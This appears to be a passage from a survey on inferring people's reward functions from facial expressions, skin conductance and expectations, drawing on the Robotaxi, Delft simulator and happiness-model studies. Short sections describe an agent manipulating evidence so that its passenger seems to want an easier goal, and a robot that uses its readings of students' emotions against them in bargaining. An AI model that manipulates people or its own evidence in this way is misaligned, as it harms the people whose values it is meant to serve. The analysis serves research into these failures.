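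Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares the data from two stages of training, one in which models imitate sample answers and another in which they learn from people's preferences. Examples from the two stages were about equally sycophantic by a measure based on the models' internal activity. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before either stage and another that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that point. Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of rewarding approval, because their three chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts.

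### When a belief-updating learner is wrong

A belief-updating agent depends on an accurate observation model. If the observer smiles at 40% of pickups and 60% of crashes, but the taxi's model reverses these percentages, the taxi will tend to mistake parked cars for passengers. After 50 crashes into parked cars, the observer has typically smiled 30 times. Each smile shifts the odds by 3 to 2 towards the object being a passenger, and each crash without a smile shifts them back by the same factor. Overall, the odds shift by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of parked cars being passengers. The taxi would then drive into parked cars as readily as one rewarded for smiles, and further crashes would make it more confident in its mistake.

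Some agents that update their beliefs from evidence also have a reason to manipulate that evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes agents that tamper directly with their own reward from agents that make the evidence point to goals that are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a car estimates that its passenger is equally likely to want a short scenic tour or a trip across town. The tour is worth 10 points if the passenger wants it and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 5. The trip across town is harder and worth at most 4 points. The car can also play a comedy show during the tour. Because its observation model is faulty, the car would count laughter at the show as approval of the tour, raising its estimate of the probability that the passenger wants the tour to 0.9. If the car scores its plans by the beliefs it will have afterwards, the show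 appears to raise the tour's value from 5 to 9 points. If it uses its current beliefs instead, the tour is worth 5 points with or without the show.

Scoring plans by current beliefs removes the incentive to manipulate, much as Hibbard's later design does by scoring future outcomes with people's present values. Robotaxi has no such incentive either, because it plans for the ranking it currently thinks most probable and doesn't consider how its actions will affect later reactions. But this doesn't correct a faulty observation model, so the car will still misinterpret the laughter if the comedy show happens to be on anyway.

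But other kinds of evidence can correct the error. Suppose the observer of the mistaken taxi has a brake pedal and is 20 times as likely to press it when the taxi is heading for a parked car as when it is heading for a passenger. Two presses shift the odds by 400 to 1, which outweighs the 58 to 1 from the misread smiles. A taxi rewarded only for smiles would have no reason to change its plans after the presses, unless braking also led to fewer smiles.

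## Whether visible reactions show what a person values

A taxi that treats a frown as evidence that someone dislikes crashes makes four assumptions:

- The person cares about the crash.
- Caring about it changes their face or body.
- The camera picks up the change, and the software registers it.
- The change has a stable meaning, so the person doesn't frown at a crash today and at a pickup tomorrow.

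Robotaxi's payments gave people a reason to care, but they couldn't make anyone's face move.

### A ride with a knob and a camera

Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), from Delft University of Technology and Siemens, examined all four assumptions in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. In a simulator on a moving platform, 32 people rode in an automated car along a straight road, around a wide right-hand bend, and up to a stop sign just after the bend. The car drove either calmly or in a more dynamic style that brought it closer to a collision before it stopped. On some rides, a pedestrian crossed at the stop sign. The car moved the same way with or without the pedestrian, except for how long it stood still.

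Throughout each ride, participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt, from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) through 5 (neutral) to 10. A webcam filmed their faces, and electrodes on two fingers measured *skin conductance*, which changes when the sweat glands become active. Participants took each of the four kinds of ride twice, with no warning about the pedestrian the first time.

Comfort fell during the bend and the braking, and fell further with the dynamic style. The pedestrian made no significant difference when the car drove calmly, but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically. Since the car moved the same way with or without the pedestrian, van Elburg and colleagues attribute the extra discomfort to what would happen if the car failed to stop. The participants evidently cared about the pedestrian even though it was only a picture on a screen.

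The team looked for facial reactions on the ride most likely to cause them, the dynamic one with the pedestrian. A neural network labelled each video frame as neutral or as one of six emotions. The team analysed 24 people and left out the other eight because their knob ratings were inconsistent or the software couldn't read their faces reliably, for reasons that included glasses, a lowered head and skin tone.

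Fifteen of the 24 showed no detectable reaction on either ride. Of the other nine, eight looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. Fear was never anyone's dominant expression.

Software errors could explain some of this. The network often mistakes fear for sadness or surprise, and a second program the team tried labelled every face neutral, even when someone made exaggerated expressions. The webcam also sat above the screen, and some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses. But van Elburg and colleagues compared the network's labels with the videos and found no obvious reactions that it had missed. They also cite an earlier simulator study in which a program labelled 94% of 31,180 passenger images neutral, 4% happy and none fearful.

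The second assumption therefore looks the weakest, because most of these people felt uncomfortable without showing it. A blank face is poor evidence that someone doesn't mind an event. Suppose 9 in 24 people visibly react to an event they dislike, as in this study, and 1 in 20 visibly react to an event they don't mind (an invented figure). The probability of a blank face is then 0.625 if the person dislikes the event and 0.95 if they don't mind it, so seeing one multiplies the odds that they don't mind by only about 1.5.

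Facial reactions also changed when passengers repeated a ride. Of the nine people who had reacted the first time, only one reacted as strongly again, four reacted more weakly, and four showed no similar reaction. They now knew what might be coming, which probably explains part of the change. Knob ratings, however, stayed fairly consistent between the two rides. A program that used only facial reactions could have inferred that most of these passengers had stopped minding.

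### What skin conductance added

The discomfort was easier to detect in people's skin. A classifier using only the time and height of the largest peak in each ride correctly distinguished calm rides from dynamic ones 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Van Elburg and colleagues also trained a network to predict the knob rating from five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 point in the middle of the scale, widening to 2 points at the ends:

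| Data the network used | Average error, in points | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car's acceleration | 1.33 | 63% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 56% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65% |

Adding skin conductance to the car's motion data improved predictions of people's ratings very little. Motion also predicted ratings much better than skin conductance did when the team tested the network on people it hadn't trained on. Predictions from skin conductance alone still correlated positively with the ratings of all 14 people tested, and the correlation was significant for 11.

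The comparison unfairly favored motion data, because every passenger took the same few rides and the network had already trained on them. A network that uses only motion predicts the same comfort for everyone on a given ride, so it can't account for a passenger who enjoys fast bends. It also has no information about the pedestrian, who doubled the drop in comfort on the dynamic rides.

To learn one person's reward function, a program needs a signal that differs between people, as skin conductance does. Van Elburg and colleagues argue that skin conductance helps predict individual discomfort. Their main evidence is that the network fitted its training data better with skin conductance than with motion. But the network may have memorized the training data, since skin conductance alone gave the largest error on new data.

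### Why arousal doesn't separate good from bad

Psychologists often describe feelings along two dimensions. *Arousal* is how intense a feeling is, and *valence* is how pleasant it is. Terror and delight both have high arousal but opposite valence. Skin conductance measures arousal, and it responds in much the same way to fear, motion sickness and mental effort.

If the Robotaxi observers had worn a perfect arousal sensor, it would have registered strong responses of about the same size to gaining $6 and losing $5, and a weak response to losing $1. A program given the three values could have identified the roadblock but couldn't have distinguished the passenger from the parked car, which leaves two possible rankings, the correct one and its exact reverse. Choosing between them at random gives a tau of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average is 0, the same as guessing without a sensor.

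Arousal is still useful when combined with other evidence. In this example, one reliable sign of valence, such as a press of the brake pedal, would be enough to choose between the two rankings.

More bodily sensors may not supply that sign. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces and emotion, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) report that summaries of hundreds of experiments show no pattern of bodily changes specific to any one emotion. An angry person's blood pressure, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same. Telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones may be easier than telling anger from fear, but a designer can't take it for granted.

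Van Elburg and colleagues mention the alternative of measuring arousal from the skin and valence from the face, but point out that their participants sometimes smiled during discomfort. A program that combined these measures would classify a sweating, smiling passenger as thrilled, even if the passenger was uncomfortable.

### Why Robotaxi's faces were more useful

Cui and colleagues used faces to rank rewards significantly better than chance, although most of the faces in van Elburg and colleagues' Delft study stayed blank. These results can both be right because the studies tested different things. Cui and colleagues collected weak evidence from every event in a Robotaxi episode, and their rankings only had to beat chance on average. Van Elburg and colleagues checked whether each person visibly reacted to one critical event. Someone whose face moves at one event in three would often show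 no reaction to that event, but could still provide enough evidence to rank rewards better than chance.

Money may have made the Robotaxi observers more expressive. A crash cost them $5, while nobody in the simulator lost money. The simulator passengers did care, as the knob shows, but perhaps not very much. Many said they enjoyed the experience, and nobody pressed the emergency stop button or mentioned wanting to.

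The two programs were also trained differently. The Delft network learned labels such as "happy" and "afraid" from photographs of other people, so when a passenger smiles after a near miss, the closest label is "happy". The Robotaxi mapping learned from gains and losses and doesn't label emotions, so if people smile in a particular way when they lose money, it can learn to treat that smile as a sign of a loss. It also uses measurements of separate facial muscles, which van Elburg and colleagues suggest trying in future because they can capture subtler movements.

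They could test this explanation by training a network on their existing recordings to predict the knob ratings from facial movements, as they did with skin conductance and motion. This would fail if people's faces didn't react, and the team saw no obvious reactions that their software had missed. But programs can sometimes use facial information that people overlook, as in the virtual warehouse, where a classifier beat a hundred annotators.

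The events also differed. A Robotaxi crash is a completed loss, whereas in the simulator the danger grew as the car approached the pedestrian and then passed without harm. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the happy faces showed relief. If so, the smiles were sincere, and a program should count them in favour of the safe stop but not the late braking before it.

The studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. The difference between the tests alone could explain the two results. A reward-trained mapping might well have done better on the simulator faces, but nobody has shown this.

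### Readouts or social signals

Psychologists disagree about why people make facial expressions. According to *basic emotion theory*, associated with Paul Ekman, each of a small set of emotions produces its own characteristic expression, so the face shows what the person feels. According to the *behavioural ecology view*, facial expressions are tools for influencing other people. In Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues' *Debate* (2015), two psychologists who support a revised form of basic emotion theory debate Alan Fridlund, the main advocate of the behavioural ecology view, and another critic. Fridlund argues that a smile tends to encourage friendly contact, and that nobody has a scientific method for confirming whether the person smiling is happy.

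Barrett and colleagues evaluated the readout view by considering each expression's *reliability*, meaning how often it appears when someone has the emotion, and its *specificity*, meaning how rarely it appears when they don't. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that these expressions aren't reliable or specific enough to infer an emotion from the face alone.

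A program that updates its beliefs when it sees a frown needs to know how often people frown at bad events and how often they frown at good ones. If people frown at 13% of bad events and 1% of good ones, a frown is 13 times as likely after a bad event, so it is strong evidence of one, even though most bad events don't produce a frown. If people also frown at 13% of good events, a frown is no evidence either way. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion, so the second rate is unknown for most expressions.

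In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined the results of many experiments and concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions. On average, the full predicted expression accompanied an emotion 13% of the time, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of the emotion people reported and the strength of their expression was 0.30.

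*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It notes that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than about three quarters of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found in social and personality research.

A correlation of 0.30 is a substantial effect for psychology, as the reply says, but it means that one measurement accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. That is very little for a program that has to interpret one person's face at one moment. Even Keltner and Cordaro, who are on the readout side of the debate, accept correlations of only 0.25 to 0.40 and agree that expressions vary with the person and the situation. They recommend also studying voice, gaze, posture and touch, and how an expression develops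 over time.

The best evidence that faces are informative comes from much larger samples. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. They used viewers' facial expressions to predict the average emotions that each video evoked. The predictions correlated at 0.26 with the emotions people reported when based on one American viewer's face per video, and at an estimated 0.70 when based on expressions averaged over many Americans.

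Averaging reactions across people cancels out individual quirks, which helps show what most people feel about a video, but a hidden reward function belongs to one person. Robotaxi instead averages over many events for the same observer. This reduces the effect of a stray smile or a missed frown, but it doesn't remove a lasting habit, such as smiling whenever something goes wrong.

Some of the evidence for social signalling comes from two studies, described by Barrett and colleagues, of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which many people consider a sign of real happiness. The eight who did so in the first study were all interacting with someone at the time. Conversation can also produce smiles in people who aren't happy. In *Emotional contagion in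 dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported feeling much angrier in one condition than in the others, but software detected no more anger in their faces. It detected about as much joy when they were angry as when they were joyful.

A reward learner only needs people to react differently to good and bad events, so neither theory has to be entirely true. But if expressions are partly for other people, they will depend on who is present. A passenger may show less when alone in a driverless car than when sitting next to a friend, but may also smile at the friend while disliking the driving. The Robotaxi observers provided useful reactions while alone with a camera, so an audience in the room isn't essential.

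### When people know the machine is watching

People can also deliberately use facial expressions to teach an agent, as they did in several systems before Robotaxi. Deliberate expressions should be easier to read. Barrett and colleagues found that people's faces match the predicted pattern for an emotion more closely when they pose it than when they feel it.

But teaching through facial expressions takes effort, and posed expressions differ from spontaneous ones. Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025), in *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, found that smiles prompted by comedy clips were smaller and slower than posed ones. A program might use such differences to tell posed smiles from spontaneous ones. However, the participants weren't trying to fool anyone, and people can produce even a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy.

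Knowing they are on camera can make people either more or less expressive. In pilot versions of Cowen and colleagues' study, some participants said they had suppressed their reactions. The researchers then told everyone to use their faces expressively, so the study's correlations may overestimate how much could be learned from filming people who received no such instruction.

A passenger who discovers that the car slows down when they wince could start wincing deliberately. Suppose the car multiplies the odds that the passenger dislikes overtaking by 6 each time they wince. Three deliberate winces would multiply those odds by 216. If the passenger wants a slower ride, this does little harm, since they are using the wince as a crude control. But the car may overestimate how much they mind, and other people may be worse off as a result. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot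 that tries to move through busy corridors without disrupting anyone. A person who manipulated it with fake reactions could make it worse for everyone else.

The machine's goals may also conflict with the person's. In *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026) had 66 students bargain with a small humanoid robot over a shared holiday. Each student negotiated twice, once with the robot using a fixed program to estimate valence and arousal from the student's face, and once with it using a program that adapted to that student. The robot tended to hold firm when its estimates rose and to concede when they fell.

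With the adaptive program, the robot's average score rose from 0.73 to 0.75 out of 1, and the students made concessions in 37% of their moves instead of 28%. The students' own scores didn't change significantly. Both increases were smaller and less certain when only the first negotiations were counted, and the study didn't check independently whether the robot read the faces correctly. The robot used its estimates of the students' feelings to bargain against them, so a student who worked out its rule would have had good reason to look unhappy but not angry. The rule adds the change in arousal to the change in valence, so enough agitation could cancel out the displeasure and make the robot hold firm.

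### Consent and European law

The Robotaxi participants agreed to be recorded, and the researchers debriefed them at the end, which helped keep their reactions spontaneous. Waiting until the end is much harder to justify in a commercial taxi, where passengers would learn what the camera was for only after the ride. Telling them first is fairer, but it may change how they react.

Cui and colleagues also warn about recording people without consent. A company could film someone's reactions to advertisements or political messages to infer their beliefs about sensitive topics, then use the results to make its messages more persuasive.

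The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). It covers systems that use biometric data, which includes facial expressions and body movements according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the European Commission's guidelines treat concluding that someone is happy as emotion recognition, but not detecting that they are smiling. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions.

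Emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, so it will have to meet additional requirements. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. As of December 2026, the ban at work and in education is in force, but the high-risk requirements do not yet apply.

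The ban wouldn't normally apply to a taxi that reads a passenger's face on a private trip, because the passenger is neither at work nor in education. It could apply if the person were a professional driver or an employee whose job was to watch test drives. The safety exception might cover a system that brakes when a driver panics, but presumably not one that learns whether the driver enjoys taking bends fast.

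It is also unclear whether a reaction mapping infers emotions, since it maps facial movements directly to reward values. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as covering emotions but apparently not intentions, while Freshfields reports that the Commission's non-binding guidelines extend it to intentions. How much someone dislikes a crash is not clearly an emotion or an intention. A company could argue that its program only estimates what an event is worth to the person, but a regulator could reply that disliking something is an emotion.

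## Matching a reaction to an event and to what the person expected

To learn from a frown, a program has to identify the event that caused it. People take a moment to react, but they react early when they see a crash coming. In the Robotaxi videos, Cui and colleagues found that gestures tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns and nods most often began about a second and a half after the event.

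### Which event a reaction belongs to

Robotaxi's reaction mapping uses a fixed window of video for each event. Cui and colleagues chose the window by trying random settings, some of which started it as early as 2.8 seconds before the event. The best setting started it at the event, so a wince in anticipation of a crash counts towards that crash only if it is still on the person's face when the taxi hits the car.

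The earlier seconds may not have helped because they often follow another event. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and hits a parked car one second later. The observer nods 1.5 seconds after the pickup and frowns 1.5 seconds after the crash. If each event's window lasts 3.6 seconds, both gestures fall inside both windows. The network receives the frames in order, so it could learn to give most weight to whatever happens about 1.5 seconds into the window. But reaction times vary, and the network can't distinguish a slow reaction to one event from a quick reaction to the next.

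Early reactions can cause a worse error. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, turns towards a parked car a second later, and hits it three seconds after that. If the observer frowns briefly at the turn, the frown falls in the pickup's window and ends before the crash's window opens, so the program counts it as evidence that the observer dislikes picking up passengers.

Even deliberate feedback has no standard delay. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their program credits each piece of feedback to what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps earlier, with the delay set to 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used the same method on another task with a delay of just over one second.

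TAMER, an older system for deliberate feedback, divides each piece of feedback among several recent actions. A reaction mapping could similarly divide a reaction among events. If a frown starts half a second after one event and 1.5 seconds after another, and delays of 1.5 seconds are three times as common as delays of half a second, three quarters of the frown would be assigned to the earlier event. This is more sensible than a fixed window, but it needs a good estimate of how often each delay occurs, including negative delays, which occur when people react before the event.

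The person may also be reacting to something other than the car. Robotaxi's observers kept their attention on the taxi, whereas a passenger might be reading messages. Suppose an attentive passenger frowns at 30% of bad events and 5% of good ones, so each frown multiplies by 6 the odds that an event was bad. If the passenger reads messages for half the ride and frowns at 10% of events during that time, whatever the car does, the overall rates are 20% for bad events and 7.5% for good ones, and each frown should multiply the odds by only about 2.7. After three frowns at the same kind of event, a program that assumes full attention has multiplied the odds by 216 when it should have multiplied them by 19.

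Cui and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Tracking the passenger's gaze would help, but people can stare at the road while thinking about an argument at home.

### Faces and the quality of a move

An observer can have a reason to react at a step that carries no reward. For example, they might frown if the taxi is about to reach a passenger and turns away. Cui and colleagues tried to train a mapping that recognized bad moves, so that the taxi could learn from that frown without waiting for a crash.

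They started from *Q-values*. The Q-value of a move is the taxi's expected return if it makes that move and then follows a given policy. The *value* of a position is the average Q-value of the moves the policy would make there, and a move's *advantage* is its Q-value minus that value. Suppose a passenger is one step away, and turning aside would delay the pickup by four steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring everything after the pickup, going straight is worth 5.70 and turning aside is worth 4.64. Under the best policy, which goes straight, turning aside has an advantage of −1.06.

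Cui and colleagues tried to predict Q-values and advantages from faces, both for the policy the taxi followed and for the best policy. They also tried to predict whether a move was optimal and how surprising it was, defining surprise as the difference between the move's two Q-values.

All six attempts failed. As soon as a network began to fit its training data, its error on other data rose, and no network ever did better than a program that ignores the face and always gives the average answer.

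Cui and colleagues suspect a problem they call *time-aliasing*. Suppose the taxi turns away from the passenger at one step and starts back at the next. The turn is labeled "not optimal" and the return "optimal", but the two windows of video overlap so much that the network receives nearly the same images of the face with opposite labels. Events that carry reward are less affected because steps without reward usually separate them.

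This explanation fits optimality and advantage better than Q-values. As the taxi approaches a passenger, the Q-value of going straight rises gradually, from 5.14 at three steps away to 5.42 and then 5.70, so similar faces get similar labels. The problem with Q-values may also have other causes. The dataset was small, and Cui and colleagues point out that they calculated returns as if episodes never ended, although each one stopped after 200 steps. It is also possible that people rarely judge a taxi move by move.

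The failure to predict surprise is weak evidence about whether people look surprised, because the definition of surprise compares two policies and leaves out what the observer thought the taxi would do.

### Better or worse than expected

Even when a reward does arrive, how people feel about it depends partly on what they expected. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose 150 times between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. Rutledge and colleagues modelled the answers with this formula:

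happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

The sums run over every choice j up to the latest one, t. CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. If they gambled, EV is the gamble's average payoff and RPE is the *prediction error*, the payoff they received minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how strongly each quantity affects a person's happiness, and w₀ is a baseline. The forgetting factor γ reduces the influence of older choices. Its average was 0.61, so a result from five choices ago had 8% of the influence of the latest one.

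On average, the formula explained 47% of the variation in a person's happiness ratings. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected payoffs. The participants started with £20 and ended with an average of £28.51, but were no happier. Their average rating fell from 60 to 54 out of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance.

In another version, with 21 people, the screen sometimes hid the result of a gamble. Good odds raised happiness even when people never learned the outcome. When they did learn it, a higher expected payoff made them less happy with the same result, which is consistent with people comparing what they get with what they expected. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern of weights in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones.

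Another laboratory published its plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 50 people. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) found that the formula explained 54% of the variation and that prediction errors again outweighed expected payoffs. But when they compared nine models, the formula was the best for only 26% of participants. For another 20%, the best model used payoffs and ignored expectations. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* also found positive weights for prediction errors in two studies of social decisions, although a model that added responsibility fitted better.

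In Robotaxi, a passenger is worth 6 points. If the observer was 90% sure of the pickup and otherwise expected nothing, the expected reward was 5.4, so the prediction error is 0.6. If they thought the pickup was 10% likely, the error is 5.4. A roadblock subtracts 1 point, but if the observer was certain that the taxi was about to hit a parked car and lose 5, the error is +4.

Prediction errors alone exaggerate the effect, because in Rutledge and colleagues' formula a good expectation also has a positive weight of its own. The last column adds the two parts together, using Vanhasbroeck and colleagues' average weights of 0.06 for the expected payoff and 0.15 for the error:

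| Event | Expected reward | Prediction error | Combined effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger, 90% expected | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Passenger, 10% expected | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.85 |
| Roadblock, nothing expected | 0 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Roadblock, crash into a parked car expected | −5 | 4 | 0.30 |

The unexpected passenger has about twice, rather than nine times, the effect of the expected one. But the roadblock still changes from bad to good when it replaces a worse crash. An observer who smiles with relief at that moment gives the program evidence that roadblocks are good, even though the observer would rather the taxi hit nothing.

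Expectations don't necessarily make the ranking wrong. Suppose that, just before each event, the observer gives probability q to the event that is about to happen and splits the rest equally between the other two kinds. The prediction errors are then 9(1 − q) for a passenger, −1.5(1 − q) for a roadblock and −7.5(1 − q) for a parked car. If the observer has no idea what is coming, q is 1/3 and the errors equal the rewards of 6, −1 and −5. If q is 0.9, the errors shrink to 0.9, −0.15 and −0.75. The order is still right, but the reactions would be much harder to detect. The order can go wrong when people expect some kinds of event more than others, for example if a taxi keeps swerving at the last moment away from parked cars and into roadblocks.

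A later experiment challenges the idea that happiness follows the size of the reward. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would pay, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Happiness followed the gap between the result and how likely people thought they were to win more closely than the gap between the points they got and the points they expected. When the odds stayed fixed, the first gap explained 50% of the variation in happiness ratings and the second explained 38%. A model that used only wins and losses, without expectations, did about as well as their best model.

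Blain and Rutledge think happiness reflects whatever people need to learn, so they would expect it to follow reward sizes in a task where people had to learn them. Robotaxi's observers already knew the sizes from the instructions, but they couldn't know where the taxi would go next. If Blain and Rutledge are right, losing $1 and losing $5 might feel much the same in such a task, which would fit the finding that observers frowned in nearly the same pattern at roadblocks and parked cars. This is only a possible explanation, because people in the happiness experiments rated their feelings on sliders, while the Robotaxi recordings show faces.

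Correct predictions may also feel good in themselves. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that studies of perception link successful prediction to positive feelings. An observer who predicted the crash might therefore look slightly pleased when it happens, despite losing $5.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's skill

People form expectations about an agent's skill as well as its next move. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

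After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, for a mild electric shock, and 50, for praise and treats. The dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, so all participants judged the same first step:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
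| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to punish. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. For example, hitting a roadblock has an advantage of −1 − (−5) = 4 points for a taxi that always hits parked cars, but −1 − 6 = −7 points for one that always collects passengers.

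People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. An alright dog that takes its usual route is doing no better or worse than before, so its advantage is 0, yet people punished it. They were probably also comparing the step with the best route, which they knew.

If reactions follow advantage, they will fade as the agent improves. Once a taxi has learned to collect passengers, for example, people will react less strongly when it collects another. A program that treats reactions as a fixed measure of reward would infer that passengers had become less valuable, and might unlearn how to collect them. MacGlashan and colleagues reported this kind of unlearning in a robot trained with TAMER, which assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current behaviour.

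Their own algorithm, COACH, avoids the problem by treating feedback as an estimate of advantage. Positive feedback makes the recent action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges to a policy if the feedback exactly equals the advantage.

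Replacing the slider with a camera would be difficult because COACH depends on whether each reaction is positive or negative, and Cui and colleagues could not predict advantage from faces. COACH also learns a policy without learning a reward function.

### Inferring expectations along with values

A friend in the next seat would probably understand a smile at a roadblock, having just watched the passenger brace for something worse. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *reverse appraisal*. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, whose review draws on work by de Melo, Carnevale, Read and Gratch from 2014, write it as an application of Bayes' rule:

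P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here, b is what the person believed would happen, d is what they wanted, e is their emotion and o is the outcome. The formula depends on how likely the emotion would be under each combination of belief and desire.

Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and the observer smiles. The program already has information that the observer dislikes hitting parked cars, but none about how they feel about roadblocks. In this example, which uses invented percentages, someone who likes roadblocks smiles at them half the time. Someone who dislikes them smiles 40% of the time if they expected a parked car and 5% of the time if they expected nothing. If both expectations are equally likely, a person who dislikes roadblocks smiles 22.5% of the time. The smile is therefore evidence that the observer likes roadblocks, because someone who likes them is about 2.2 times as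 likely to smile as someone who dislikes them.

Suppose the observer also frowned just before the collision, and that people are eight times as likely to frown then if they expect to hit a parked car. The probability that the observer expected to hit one rises from 50% to 89%. Someone who dislikes roadblocks would then smile 36% of the time, and the odds fall to 1.4 to 1. Because of the earlier frown, the program can treat the smile as possible relief. A few roadblocks with no parked car nearby would help show whether the observer dislikes roadblocks, because someone who does would rarely smile at those.

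People seem to reason in much this way. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) gave people information about a character's emotional reactions and asked what the character had wanted and expected. Participants could infer the character's desires in every experiment. They could also infer the beliefs of a character who had only watched the event, if they saw reactions to both the expected and the actual outcome. Seeing both reactions wasn't enough to infer beliefs when the character had caused the event by an action that made little sense given the character's beliefs and desires. A Bayesian model's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.95 or higher.

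Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, found a similar difficulty in five-year-olds. When a character looked just as pleased or displeased after an outcome as before it, the children could tell what the character wanted but could not consistently tell what the character had expected.

The correlation of 0.95 is less encouraging for a reward learner than it looks, because it measures agreement with other people's judgments about a character, and people can share a mistaken judgment. Ong and colleagues also point out that the models of Wu and colleagues and de Melo and colleagues both assume that observers recognize the emotion perfectly. A camera in a taxi would often record a blank face, from which the emotion would be hard to recognize.

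A practical version would need a model of what the observer expects. This is fairly easy in Robotaxi because the program has the taxi's position and moves when it updates its ranking, even though the network that processes the face does not. The program could simulate an observer who guesses the taxi's plan from its movements. Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three plans, and the taxi takes two steps that are each twice as likely under the passenger plan as under either of the others. The probability of the passenger plan rises to two thirds. If the observer expects the taxi to reach its target, the expected reward rises from 0 to 3 points, and picking up the passenger gives a prediction error of 3 instead of 6. The program would have to repeat this calculation for each possible ranking, because an observer who liked roadblocks would hope for different moves.

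Real observers may not reason like the simulated one, and nobody told Robotaxi's participants that the taxi had three plans. To check, researchers could pause a training session and ask people what they expect to happen next. They would also need to train a network on reactions to expected and unexpected versions of each event, which requires more than 51 recorded episodes, and use a window that opens before the event, because the reaction to the expected outcome comes before the event.

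*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* offers a more detailed starting point. It models how observers of a game infer a player's preferences and beliefs, use them to work out how the player will evaluate the result, and predict the player's emotions from that evaluation. A reward learner could run such a model for every candidate reward function and compare the predicted emotions with the person's facial expression. But the model describes how people think emotions work, so researchers would still need to test its predictions against real reactions.

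No published system appears to infer a person's reward function and their changing expectations together from spontaneous reactions. Cui and colleagues allow for expectations in their formal description of the problem, but their program doesn't estimate them, and they suggest adding this in future work.

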